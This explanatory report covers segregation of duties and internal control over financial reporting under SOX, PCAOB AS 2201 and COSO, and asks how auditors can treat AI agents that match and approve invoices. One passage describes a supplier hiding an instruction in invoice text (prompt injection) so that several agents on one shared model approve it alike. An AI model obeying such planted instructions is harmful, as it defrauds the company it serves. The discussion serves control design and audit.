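# AI agents in segregation of duties and internal control over financial reporting

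## How companies divide duties, and what changes when an agent does the work

Internal control is the process through which a company's board, management and staff get reasonable assurance that the company will meet its objectives. In segregation of duties, one of its oldest techniques, a company has different parties approve spending, handle money and goods, keep records and check those records, so that no one party can make an error or commit a fraud and then hide it. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX), companies listed in the United States have had to report on whether their controls over financial reporting work. Most judge those controls against the COSO framework, a set of five components and 17 principles. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint body of five US accounting, finance and auditing associations, published the framework's current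 version in 2013.

Companies now give parts of this work to AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and act on other software through tools. An agent can match an invoice to an order, approve the invoice and post it to the books. Companies developed segregation of duties for work done by people, so the first example is a purchase handled only by people.

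### A $48,000 invoice

Suppose a manufacturer needs 40 pumps at $1,200 each. A buyer sends a purchase order to a supplier on the company's approved list. When the pumps arrive, a receiving clerk counts them and records a goods receipt. The supplier's invoice for $48,000 goes to an accounts payable clerk, who performs a three-way match by comparing the invoice with the purchase order, to confirm that the company agreed to the price and quantity, and with the goods receipt, to confirm that the pumps arrived. A finance manager approves the invoice, and a treasury analyst releases the bank transfer. A ledger accountant posts the transaction, recording $48,000 more in pumps and $48,000 less in cash. At the end of the month, another accountant who took no part in these steps performs the bank reconciliation, comparing the bank statement with the ledger and investigating every difference.

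The expense of using seven people for forty pumps makes sense because the steps fall into four duties that conflict with one another: authorization, custody of assets, record-keeping and reconciliation.

| Step | Who performs it | Duty | What the same person could do with a second duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | Authorization | With receiving: order 40 pumps, record 40, take ten home |
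| Goods receipt | Receiving clerk | Custody of goods | With matching: record a delivery that never came and clear the invoice for it |
| Three-way match | Accounts payable clerk | Record-keeping | With approval: enter a wrong amount and approve it |
| Approval | Finance manager | Authorization | With payment: approve a false invoice and pay it to a private account |
| Payment | Treasury analyst | Custody of cash | With posting: divert the transfer and book it as paid to the supplier |
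| Posting | Ledger accountant | Record-keeping | With reconciliation: post a false entry and explain away the difference |
| Bank reconciliation | Second accountant | Reconciliation | With payment: mark a missing transfer as cleared |

When the buyer also receives goods, the same person writes both the order and the receipt, so the two documents can agree even if the goods never arrived. The accounts payable clerk still performs the match correctly, but the company pays $12,000 for ten pumps it does not have. A control can be carried out exactly as the manual prescribes and still miss the error when one person holds two duties that the control depends on being separate.

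Honest mistakes get through in the same way. Suppose the accounts payable clerk types $84,000 instead of $48,000. If the clerk also approves the entry, they are more likely to see the number they meant to type, whereas a finance manager who opens the file will see three documents that disagree with the entry.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress and sets their control standards, divides duties a little differently. Its *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025) separate authorizing a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the related assets. The aim is still to keep any one person from controlling all the key aspects of a transaction.

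For larger sums, many companies add dual authorization, which means an action takes effect only after two separate parties approve it. GAO suggests approval from several levels or units for transactions that carry more risk. If the manufacturer sets its limit at $25,000, the pump invoice needs approval from the finance manager and then from the controller, who runs the accounting department. This arrangement is weaker than it looks because two approvers usually review the same file, so a forged receipt that fools the first may well fool the second. The buyer and the receiving clerk, by contrast, know different things about the pumps. The same caution applies to any maker and checker, the parties that respectively prepare a transaction and review or approve it.

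### Why two parties are better than one

Companies segregate duties so that an error has to get past two independent parties before it does harm, and a fraud requires two people to collude.

The first idea depends mostly on the checker being independent. A checker who has the same training as the maker, reads the same document and trusts the maker's work will miss much of what the maker missed. Their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same items, so the checker catches fewer of the maker's errors than the checker's own error rate suggests.

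Segregating duties also makes fraud less tempting and more likely to be exposed. A treasury analyst who wants to steal $48,000 but has no access to the ledger must approach a colleague who does, and that colleague may refuse, report the conversation or ask for a share. But GAO concedes that segregation cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, because two or more employees may act together. If an organization has too few staff to split the work, GAO expects management to design alternative controls. In a ten-person firm, for example, the owner might personally open every bank statement.

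### What counts as a control, and how one fails

SOX concerns one part of internal control, called internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 2201* (2007) defines ICFR as a process that a company's top executives design or supervise, and that its board, management and other personnel carry out, to give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable. ICFR covers keeping accurate records of transactions and assets, spending only with proper authorization, and preventing or detecting in time any unauthorized use of assets that could materially affect the statements. "Material" means, roughly, big or important enough to matter to an investor. For the pumps, the ledger should be right, someone with authority should have approved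 the purchase, and nobody should have stolen the pumps or the cash.

Section 302 of SOX requires executives to certify the company's periodic reports. Section 404(a) requires management to assess ICFR each year, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to it at some companies. If management or the auditor reports that ICFR is not effective, that report is called an adverse report.

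Each control has a performer, the party that carries out its steps, and an owner, the named person who is accountable for it. The accounts payable clerk performs the three-way match, and the head of accounts payable might own it. In a small department, one person may be both. When software performs the match, a person still has to own it.

Controls also differ in timing. The match is preventive because it stops a bad invoice before it is paid. The bank reconciliation is detective because it finds a bad payment afterwards. Companies generally want both kinds, but GAO tells agencies to consider preventive controls first because they generally cost less for what they achieve. GAO also notes that a detective control's effectiveness depends on how quickly the problem is corrected. A reconciliation on the 31st does little good if the $48,000 left on the 3rd and the account that received it is empty.

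A person can match the three documents by hand, but more often the purchasing software does it, using an automated control that blocks any invoice that differs from the order or the receipt by more than a set tolerance. When a finance manager clicks "approve" in a workflow, relying on what the screen displays, GAO counts the control as partially automated. Management review controls also depend on a person. For example, the manager might examine the month's spending on parts, notice that it has risen by a third and ask why.

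The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than controls people perform, provided that the IT general controls work. These govern who can access systems, who can change them and how they run. An auditor who has tested a fully automated control may rely on that test in later years after checking that the general controls remain effective and the automated control has not changed. The general controls matter because anyone who can raise the tolerance from 2 percent to 50 percent without being noticed can effectively disable the match without changing an invoice. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's examples of control problems include this kind of failure, in which a faulty IT general control causes an application control to fail.

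Controls can fail in design or in operation. A design failure means that a necessary control is missing, or that it would not work even if everyone followed it. If a company compares invoices only with orders and never with receipts, even a careful clerk will pay for pumps that never arrived. In an operating failure, the control is well designed but not followed properly, as when a clerk with a December backlog clears forty invoices without opening the receipts. The PCAOB also counts it as an operating failure if whoever performs the control lacks the necessary authority or competence.

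Either kind of failure is a deficiency, and the rules grade deficiencies by severity. Suppose a misstatement of $2 million would be material for this manufacturer, whose buyers can also record goods receipts. If the gap exists only at one small warehouse that buys $150,000 of parts a year, it is probably a plain deficiency. At a plant that buys $1.5 million a year, it could be a significant deficiency, which is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. If every site has the gap and $60 million of purchases pass through with no other check, the company very likely has a material weakness, which is a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time.

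Under PCAOB standards, the severity of a deficiency depends on the possibility and potential size of a misstatement, whether or not one has occurred, so the third case is a material weakness even if every buyer is honest. Another control, such as a monthly stock count by someone outside purchasing, can reduce the severity, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. Small deficiencies that affect the same account can add up to a material weakness, and one material weakness is enough to make the company's ICFR ineffective.

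*The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) describes a material weakness that the advertising group Interpublic disclosed in its 2003 annual report. The weakness was in how the group processed and monitored transactions between its own companies. Those transactions must cancel out when a group combines its accounts, so failing to track them can distort the totals. Companies were then using an earlier definition of material weakness, based on "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement. Poor segregation of duties was one of the more common weaknesses in those first disclosures.

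### The same principle in computing

Computer scientists have a principle similar to segregation of duties, called separation of privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for shared computer systems in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. They credited the computer scientist Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle applied to computers, and gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the two-person rule for firing nuclear weapons as examples. Once different parties hold the keys, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Accountants segregate duties for the same reasons, so that a second person can catch an accident and a breach of trust requires an accomplice.

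Saltzer and Schroeder allowed the keys to go to "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", while GAO refers to dividing duties among different people. Under the computing version of the principle, a program can be the second party as long as it is distinct from the first.

David Clark and David Wilson brought the principle back to accounting in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military security had mostly tried to keep secrets from leaking, while a business most needs to keep fraud and error out of its records. They proposed that users should change important data only through approved procedures, as a bookkeeper changes the ledger only through balanced entries. The system would keep a list of who may run which procedure on which data, and the company would write that list so that no one person could complete a purchase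 alone. Under their most basic rule, a person who certifies a procedure may not also run it.

A company can enforce such a list in two ways. Under static separation, nobody may hold two conflicting roles, so a person with the payment role can never also have the approval role. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both roles but may not use both on the same transaction. For example, two finance managers could each prepare and approve invoices, but the software would stop them from approving invoices they had prepared themselves. The dynamic rule suits small teams and holiday cover much better, but it requires the software to track who did what to each invoice.

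Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, took a dynamic policy from commercial practice and argued that the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers could not implement it with their own mechanisms alone. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. By their account, it enforced a sensible separation of duty but did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules. Companies were therefore already separating duties in ways the formal models did not cover, and a system's failure to fit a model did not show whether its separation worked.

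Under both kinds of separation, the software compares accounts but cannot detect who or what is using them. One employee with two logins therefore passes the test, and so does one AI model running under two logins.

### What an agent changes

A script or a fixed rule does what somebody programmed. So do the software robots that many finance departments use to copy figures between systems, even when their instructions contain quite a few if-then branches. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) places these tools outside its definition of AI. It describes agents as models that plan, execute and adapt multi-step tasks to reach a goal, often using outside tools or data. One of its examples is an agent that pulls account balances, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks, escalates exceptions and compiles the results for review.

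Fixed rules and agents handle slightly odd documents differently. Suppose the $48,000 invoice reads "pump assemblies, two lots of 20" and the order reads "40 pumps". A fixed rule that compares descriptions finds a mismatch and blocks the invoice, and a clerk spends ten minutes resolving it. An agent can read both lines, check the supplier's catalogue, conclude that they describe the same goods and pass the invoice. It will usually be right, which is why companies want agents. Occasionally the two lots will be a cheaper model, and the agent will pass the invoice with an explanation as fluent as the one it gives for a correct match.

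COSO calls such systems probabilistic rather than deterministic and advises companies to treat their outputs as claims that need validation. Their behavior can also change when a vendor updates the model, even if nobody at the company has changed anything. An auditor who relies on last year's test of an automated match assumes that the match hasn't changed since, and when an agent does the matching, the company has to establish that this is true.

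If one agent takes on more of the seven steps, so that it matches, approves, pays, posts and reconciles, the company has the same problem as with a clerk who holds every duty. The company can divide the steps among several agents, each with its own account and permissions, perhaps under an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts to the others. An access chart would show these duties as properly segregated, but it is unclear whether the arrangement achieves the purpose of segregation, because agents that run on the same model may misread the same invoice in the same way.

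Agents also change how collusion works. An agent has no personal finances, so it lacks the usual motive for theft. But agents read what outsiders send them, and a supplier could hide an instruction in the text of an invoice (prompt injection). If the matching agent and the approving agent both read that invoice, the same deception could work on both, and the supplier would need no accomplice inside the company. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least common mechanism, is to minimize the mechanisms that all users share and depend on. They had shared variables and operating-system code in mind, but a single model behind every approval is also a shared mechanism, on a larger scale.

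Agents could, however, make segregation of duties affordable for firms that cannot hire seven people, and an agent does not skip receipts in December to leave work early. A company might also give an agent one duty and leave the conflicting ones with people, or build its agents on different models.

Which of these arrangements is good enough depends on three questions. Can an agent count as the performer of a control under the Sarbanes-Oxley rules and the COSO framework? Which kinds of control do companies say fail most often, and are those the ones agents would take over? When the maker and the checker are both agents, how much assurance does the second approval add?

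## What the Sarbanes-Oxley rules say about who performs a control

In the five years after Congress passed SOX, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and the PCAOB wrote the main rules on ICFR. Finance software at the time mostly followed fixed instructions, so the rules cover controls that people perform and controls that software performs automatically. An AI agent that approves an invoice does not fit easily into either category. A few phrases in one SEC rule and one auditing standard determine whether the agent can count as the control's performer.

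### The operative words

Public companies have had to keep internal accounting controls since the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019). The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2003), the final rule that implemented section 404(a), requires companies to include management's report on ICFR in each annual report. The SEC (2007) later issued guidance on how management can evaluate ICFR. Following that guidance is one way to satisfy the SEC's rules, but management may use another method.

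Under section 404(b), the audit firm "shall attest to, and report on, the assessment made by the management" (OpenJurist, *15 USC 7262*). Section 302 requires the principal executive and financial officers to sign a certification. In the Government Publishing Office's 2011 edition of the SEC's rules, that certification covers their responsibility for "designing, establishing and maintaining" ICFR. These provisions hold particular people responsible for the system as a whole but do not specify who or what performs each control.

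Exchange Act Rule 13a-15(f), as it currently appears in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines ICFR as a process "effected by the issuer's board of directors, management and other personnel". COSO's definition of internal control has nearly the same phrase. Although "personnel" ordinarily means people, the definition doesn't exclude controls that no person carries out. The PCAOB repeats it in paragraph .A5 of AS 2201, and paragraphs .B28 to .B33 of the same standard cover entirely automated controls. People can effect a process by choosing, configuring and supervising the software that runs it.

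AS 2201 is more specific about the performer.

| Paragraph of AS 2201 | Operative words | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|
| .42 | "persons possessing the necessary authority and competence to perform the control effectively" | Testing whether a control's design would work |
| .44 | "whether the person performing the control possesses the necessary authority and competence" | Testing whether the control works in practice |
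| .A3 | "does not possess the necessary authority or competence" | Defining a deficiency in operation |
| .47 | "Whether the control relies on performance by an individual or is automated" | Judging how risky the control is |
| .A5, note | "a process that involves human diligence and compliance" | Explaining why ICFR can fail |
| .B28 | "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure" | Allowing lighter repeat tests of automated controls |

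Suppose the pump manufacturer has an agent approve supplier invoices, including the one for $48,000, instead of the finance manager. An auditor could treat the agent as a substitute for the manager, as an automated control, or as a tool the manager uses while still performing the control, and would run different tests in each case.

### The agent in the manager's place

If only the performer has changed, the auditor has to establish the agent's authority and its competence, just as with the manager.

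The manager's authority normally rests on a document stating who may approve what, up to what amount. For the agent, the auditor would look for an equivalent, meaning a decision by someone entitled to delegate the power, a dollar limit, and an account that enforces the limit. The manufacturer requires two approvals above $25,000, so the document would also have to state whether the agent counts as one of them. Companies may well have no such document. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a practitioner's account of agents in regulated finance, describes access reviews that found agents' accounts with no role to justify their permissions. The company had built its roles around human employees with defined job duties. Such excessive access leads to adverse audit findings even if nobody has exploited it.

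Competence is harder to establish from documents, since an agent has no qualifications or work history. In a note to paragraph .18, the PCAOB defines competence as reaching and keeping a level of understanding that lets a person perform the assigned tasks ably. It wrote that definition for people whose work an auditor wants to rely on, but apart from the word "person" little in it excludes a machine. The auditor could test the agent by re-performance, using the documents behind past approvals to decide each one again. Paragraph .50 ranks re-performance above inquiry, observation and inspection as a source of evidence. Trials in which AI models kept a company's books suggest what such a test might find.

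AS 2201 doesn't specify how many approvals the auditor should redo. Paragraph .46 ties the amount of evidence needed to the risk associated with the control, and paragraph .54 adds that more extensive testing provides more evidence. If the agent wrongly approves a share *p* of invoices, and the errors fall at random, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of *n* approvals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who finds no errors in 25 approvals can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 11 percent. With 60 error-free approvals, that limit drops to about 5 percent, and getting it under 1 percent takes 299.

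Under paragraph .48, a control can be effective despite some deviations. It would take 42 wrongly approved pump invoices to reach the $2 million that would be material for this manufacturer. That many errors of the same kind are more plausible from an agent than from a group of managers, because one agent may handle every invoice at every site and misread the same wording each time. If 1 percent of invoices have that wording, a random sample of 60 has a 55 percent chance of containing none of them. An auditor who worries about this should deliberately pick unusual invoices as well as sampling at random.

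Treating the agent as a stand-in for the manager also conflicts with the text, because paragraphs .42, .44 and .A3 all refer to a person. Taken literally, they mean either that the control is deficient whenever an agent performs it, however good the agent is, or that the authority-and-competence test does not apply to agents and nothing replaces it. Neither result helps an auditor decide whether the pump invoice got a proper review.

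Some of the usual audit procedures also lose their value when an agent performs the control. Under paragraph .38, the auditor asks the company's staff probing questions during a walkthrough, which follows one transaction from start to finish. An agent will answer any such question fluently, but its account of a decision need not match what led to it. Paragraph .47 already lists changes in the key people who perform a control as a source of risk. A vendor's update can suddenly replace the model behind every approval, whereas a company replaces its managers one at a time.

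The PCAOB's note to paragraph .44 offers a partial solution. When a company, typically a small one, uses a third party to help with financial reporting, the auditor may consider the combined competence of the company's staff and the outside party. The note concerns ordinary outside help, but by analogy an auditor could assess the agent together with the employee who supervises it. The test would then again include a person, who would need to understand the work.

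### The agent as an automated control

Companies have a practical reason to call the agent an automated control, because auditors can often test automated controls by checking very few items.

A few items are enough because a fixed program applies the same instructions to every invoice. For example, a three-way match might have a 2 percent tolerance, which is $960 on the $48,000 pump order. The auditor enters an invoice for $48,900, which should pass, another for $49,000, which should not, and a third with no goods receipt. If the program handles all three correctly, it will treat other invoices that meet the same conditions the same way, so the auditor needs only one item for each condition, however many invoices the company receives.

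The PCAOB calls carrying such a result over to later years "benchmarking" (paragraph .B29). The auditor has to confirm that the control has not changed and consider the data and settings it depends on (paragraph .B30), such as the 2 percent tolerance. After some time, the auditor also has to test the control again (paragraph .B33).

An auditor cannot safely infer how an agent will handle one invoice from how it handled another. A language model produces text by choosing among likely continuations, so it may give different answers to the same file on different runs. A company can reduce that variation by having the model always choose the likeliest continuation, but a small change in an invoice's wording may still change the outcome. An auditor who sees the agent correctly accept "pump assemblies, two lots of 20" still does not know how it will handle "pump kits, 2 × 20". Because nobody can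 list all the conditions and test one example of each, the auditor has to return to testing a sample, possibly of hundreds of invoices.

Carrying an agent's test result forward is also hard. Under paragraph .B31, a control suits benchmarking if the auditor can match it to a defined program, the application rarely changes, and a reliable record shows when the company last changed the programs in use. An agent's decision may depend on the model, the written instructions, the tools it can call and the documents it retrieves. The company can track changes to its own instructions, but for a vendor's model, the vendor must announce changes or let the company stay on a fixed version. A fixed version prevents changes to the model, but the model may still handle a new wording badly.

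The timing of an update can add to the problem. Suppose the vendor replaces the model on September 1, and the auditor has drawn 60 approvals spread evenly over the calendar year. Only 20 of them test the new model. If all 20 are correct, the auditor can rule out only error rates above about 14 percent. The opinion on ICFR concerns the position at year-end, so it depends on the new model. Paragraph .53 lets the auditor ignore a replaced control for that opinion if the new one has been in effect long enough to test, but an update on December 20 leaves only eleven days. For the audit of the financial statements, paragraph .B4 requires evidence from the whole period in which the auditor relies on a control, so the old model may need its own sample.

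Audit firms have extended the automated category beyond fixed matching rules. In KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024), a software robot compares a bank balance with the ledger and automatically closes the reconciliation if the difference is within a set threshold. KPMG calls the robot the "control operator" and classes the result as an automated control, which is uncontroversial because the robot follows rules. In another example, a machine-learning tool matches documents for royalty statements, calculates variances and learns which outliers deserve investigation from people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. KPMG also treats this as an automated control, alongside a manager's review of how staff resolved the flagged items.

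In the royalty example, the manager reviews only what the tool flags. If the tool has learned to treat a false royalty claim as a seasonal effect, the manager never sees the claim. KPMG advises that systems with probabilistic outputs often need more human involvement, and therefore more manual controls, than systems with predictable outputs.

The automated reading works best for the fixed checks that a company puts around an agent. If the purchasing software blocks any invoice more than 2 percent over the order, whatever the agent concludes, an overcharge on the pump invoice cannot exceed $960, and an auditor can benchmark that block in the ordinary way. The agent could still accept the wrong pumps, so the auditor needs to test a sample of that part of its work.

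### The agent as the manager's tool

The wording of AS 2201 is easiest to satisfy if the agent only prepares the decision. The agent reads the three documents and recommends approval, and the finance manager examines the file and approves or refuses. KPMG writes that when a person reviews or redoes an AI system's output before it goes further, "the entity is placing reliance on the manual control activity". The firm compares this to a manager checking a subordinate's papers. In its example, a generative AI system drafts the note on property and equipment for the financial statements, a staff accountant checks the draft independently, and the accounting manager's existing review does not change.

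The auditor then tests the manager's authority and competence, and whether the manager reviewed the invoices. The sample size is the same as for any manual control of similar risk, and the arithmetic of 25, 60 and 299 approvals also applies. The auditor also has to check that the screen shows the manager complete and accurate documents. A manager who sees only the agent's summary won't know that a receipt is missing if the summary doesn't mention it.

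The main weakness of this control is the volume of invoices the manager has to review. If the agent prepares 300 a day and a proper review takes five minutes each, the manager needs 25 hours. A manager who clears them in one hour spends 12 seconds on each. The system records 300 approvals either way, so the auditor needs other evidence of review, such as which documents the manager opened, how often they rejected a recommendation, and whether they caught errors planted in the queue. If the manager has stopped reviewing, the control has a deficiency in operation under paragraph .A3 even if every recommendation was right, because nobody performed the control as the company designed it.

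The description also fails if the agent acts first. Suppose the agent approves invoices and releases payments during the week, and on Friday the manager reads a list of what it approved. The agent is now performing the preventive control, and the manager is performing a detective control over the agent's work. Under paragraph .23, a control that monitors other controls may let the auditor test those controls less, but it cannot replace them unless it is precise enough to catch the misstatement on its own. Skimming a list of supplier names and amounts would not catch forged receipts.

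Paragraph .41 tells auditors to select controls based on whether they address the risk, "rather than on how the control is labeled", so a company cannot choose among these descriptions just by writing one into its control manual. For the pump invoice, the auditor would want to know what could have stopped a bad payment. If it was the manager's own examination, the control is manual, and if it was a fixed tolerance, the control is automated. If it was the agent's judgment, it is sensible to require both a sample as large as a manual control of that risk would need and evidence of the change and access controls that auditors expect around software.

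### Can an executive certify an agent's work?

The chief executive still has to sign a certification even if the auditor can test the agent. Alex Li, in a paper on the research repository Zenodo, argues that agents weaken that certification. Li says SOX assumes that humans design, operate and monitor controls, that someone can identify the operators and hold them accountable, and that controls are deterministic, observable and reproducible. Li finds six structural gaps between these assumptions and the properties of autonomous agents. The main one is that an executive who certifies "reasonable assurance" cannot meaningfully evaluate processes whose decision logic is neither transparent nor reproducible, so the certification becomes "epistemically attenuated", meaning that it gives investors less information.

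In a later version, Li claims more carefully that the certification "may be attenuated" when important reporting processes depend on opaque or variable logic or on decisions that an auditor cannot reconstruct. Li replaces the assumption that controls are deterministic with the assumption that people can reconstruct the audit evidence. This version is easier to defend because manual controls were never deterministic. Two competent managers can disagree about an invoice, and the same manager may decide differently on another day.

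An article in Corporate Compliance Insights distinguishes AI that supports a person's decision, such as by summarizing material for a board meeting, from AI whose output enters the records an officer attests to, such as a proposed journal entry. According to the article, most finance teams configure both the same way, which leaves the officer accountable for the difference. It cites March 2026 research by the advisory firm WTW on the consequences for section 302 certifications. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function*, by the consultancy Uniqus, lists four assumptions that agents challenge: that a person is responsible for each judgment, that systems behave deterministically, that roles can enforce segregation of duties, and that changes arrive through managed releases. Uniqus still regards the COSO framework as sound.

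Executives have always certified the results of systems they cannot inspect. A chief executive does not read the accounting software's source code or sit beside the clerk who matches invoices, and would not learn much about the clerk's reasoning by doing so. The PCAOB accepts this. Under paragraphs .B17 to .B27 of AS 2201, when a company hands part of its accounting to an outside provider, the auditor can rely on another auditor's report about the provider's controls. In paragraph .B32, the PCAOB suggests that benchmarking can be especially effective for purchased software whose vendor keeps the source code closed. Executives certify reasonable assurance, which they can get from tests without understanding how the system works.

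This reply adequately addresses opacity, but under paragraph .B32 closed code helps only if the possibility of program changes is remote. When a vendor locks the code of ordinary purchased software, the company's own staff can't alter the control. They can't alter a model that the vendor hosts either, but the vendor can change it at any time. The comparison with older software therefore holds for a model whose version stays fixed, but much less well for one that changes without notice.

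Whether anyone can reconstruct a decision depends on the records and the task. For the pump invoice, the company can keep the three documents, the agent's instructions, the model version and the action taken, so that an accountant who has never seen the agent can repeat the match in a few minutes and tell whether the approval was right. Li's argument is stronger when the agent estimates how much customers will fail to pay. No document contains the correct answer, so a reviewer has to judge the reasoning, and the agent's written reasoning may not be what produced the figure. The missing human operator is the easier problem, because a company can give each agent its own account and name an employee who is responsible for it.

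### What regulators and auditors ask for

The amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on December 15, 2026 do not change the paragraphs on authority and competence. They revise paragraph .09, on planning, and add paragraph .99. The PCAOB's attention to AI has shown in its inspections, and according to Uniqus' *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026), the board's 2026 inspection priorities signal more scrutiny of how auditors evaluate AI in their clients' systems, including the IT general controls over it. Inspectors can press audit firms to gather better evidence without first deciding whether an agent is a "person". KPMG cites a June 2024 SEC statement on disclosure when it warns that companies may have to tell investors how they use AI, what risks it brings and how their boards oversee it. Those disclosures would not settle how a company should classify an AI agent that gives approvals.

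KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) lists questions for management to settle before or while deploying agents, and many of them apply the authority-and-competence test to software. On authority, KPMG asks who may create or modify an agent, who approves that permission, and whether the agent has its own user ID or runs under a shared service account, which weakens the audit trail. On competence, it asks how the company tests an agent's logic and output before use, and how it reviews new models and updates. It also asks what logs of the agent's actions exist and who reviews them. KPMG says companies should treat agents as privileged system users, with the least access they need and a way for people to shut them down.

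KPMG also asks whether a company has checked for conflicts of duties before it lets several agents run a process, and whether those agents share a model. AS 2201 has no equivalent to the question about shared models. Auditors apply the authority-and-competence test to each performer separately, so two agents that miss the same errors could both pass it.

Many companies will get their agents from the vendor of their accounting software, and the usual evidence about vendors may not be enough. An auditor often relies on a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor describes and tests a provider's controls that matter to its customers' financial reporting. KPMG cautions that a standard SOC 1 report may not cover the risks of agents, and that a vendor's AI certification generally does not directly address the risks relevant to ICFR. In paragraph .B20, the PCAOB allows other evidence, such as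 the customer independently re-performing selected items. At the pump manufacturer, an accountant could redo a sample of the vendor agent's approvals each month. This would take much less work than checking every invoice, and it would reveal a change in the model's behavior sooner than an annual report from the vendor's auditor.

### Fewer companies with an outside attestation

All of this testing assumes that an outside auditor has to report on ICFR. Today, most companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million need this section 404(b) attestation, except low-revenue companies and some recently listed ones. On May 19, 2026, the SEC announced a proposal that would require it of far fewer companies. The proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026, File S7-2026-18), would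 limit the requirement to "large accelerated filers" and raise the threshold for that status from $700 million to $2 billion of public float. A company would have to reach that threshold in two consecutive years and have been reporting to the SEC for 60 months, up from 12.

The SEC estimates that about 81 percent of reporting companies would fall outside the category. These companies account for only 6.5 percent of total public float. The SEC's main argument is that attestation would remain where most investors' money is, while smaller companies would avoid a cost that burdens them more heavily. The agency hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to go public and stay public. It also acknowledges that attestation makes management's disclosures more reliable and may reveal a material weakness that management missed or misclassified.

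George Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects in a comment letter that the proposal would make non-attestation the default for about 81 percent of the domestic registrants the SEC analyzed. He calculates that about 1,600 companies would no longer need an attestation they now obtain, a cut of 58 percent. They include some very large companies, such as the power-equipment maker GE Vernova, which has a public float of $144 billion. It would qualify for the exemption because it has been reporting for less than 60 months since it separated from General Electric. Georgiev also calls the evidence that lower compliance costs lead to more listings "mixed at best". The comment period closed on July 20, and the rule was still a proposal at the end of October 2026.

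An exempt company's management would still assess ICFR and report on it, its officers would still sign, and an auditor would still audit the financial statements. But the authority-and-competence test is part of a standard for auditors, and the SEC's 2007 guidance lets management choose how to evaluate ICFR. If the pump manufacturer had a public float of $900 million, its management could classify the approval agent as an automated control, test it on three invoices and report that ICFR is effective, and no outside firm would have to attest to that conclusion.

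## COSO's guidance on software robots and generative AI

The pump manufacturer's management has to judge its controls against a framework such as COSO's, whether or not an outside firm attests to the result. COSO has issued two guides that apply its 2013 framework to newer software. The 2024 guide covers software robots that follow fixed rules, and the 2026 guide covers generative AI, including agents.

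### Robots that follow rules

Robotic process automation is software that imitates a user's clicks and typing to carry out a repetitive task. At the pump manufacturer, a robot could open each invoice, copy the supplier number and amount into the purchasing system and press "submit". Companies can set up such robots cheaply without changing the underlying systems, and employees outside the IT department often build their own. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), the guide that COSO commissioned, attributes many of the control problems to how easy robots are to set up. Auditors and IT specialists had told researchers about security weaknesses, uncontrolled growth in the number of robots, and companies that no longer knew how their own processes worked.

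The guide sets out 14 control requirements. A company must keep an inventory of all robots that run unattended, recording each one's purpose, location, version and assigned responsibilities. Only people whose jobs require it may access a robot's code, and whoever develops and tests a change may not also move it into live use. The company must test each robot on the different paths a process can take, retest it after every change, and keep logs that let an auditor retrace and reproduce what the robot did.

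Eulerich and colleagues call for the robot's developers to gain competence through training and certification. They do not need to ask whether the robot itself is competent, because it does what a developer programmed, and tests can show whether the programming is correct.

Robots can still defeat segregation of duties. The consulting firm Protiviti describes a transaction that one person must initiate and another must review. If the reviewer can also trigger the robot that initiates the transaction, the reviewer effectively holds both duties, even though the system may record the robot's account as the initiator. The company therefore has to check who can start the robot, because the robot's account doesn't prove that a second person was involved. That check works less well for an agent that starts automatically whenever an invoice arrives.

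### Eight capability types

COSO released *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* on February 23, 2026. Eulerich and Wood wrote it with three co-authors, including employees of EY and Meta. They advise companies to ask first whether a task needs generative AI, since a fixed program may do it more reliably and with less risk. For instance, when an invoice has the same wording as the order, the manufacturer's existing three-way match is the better tool.

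Because product names change so quickly, COSO classifies generative AI by what it does. The last column applies each type to the pump purchase.

| Capability type | COSO's example | At the pump manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | Extract details from support emails | Read the quantity and total from the invoice |
| Data transformation and integration | Apply standard product categories across online stores | Convert "two lots of 20" into 40 units |
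| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders | Match the pump invoice and post it |
| Workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution | Run reconciliations, assign follow-up tasks and escalate exceptions | Send the invoice to an approver and chase a missing receipt |
| Judgment, forecasting and insight generation | Predict customer demand | Estimate how long the pumps will last |
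| Monitoring and continuous review | Find likely equipment failures in sensor data | Flag a second invoice for the same pumps |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarization | Condense new privacy rules | Summarize the supplier's contract |
| Human–AI collaboration | Write code that a programmer reviews | Answer a clerk's questions about the invoice |

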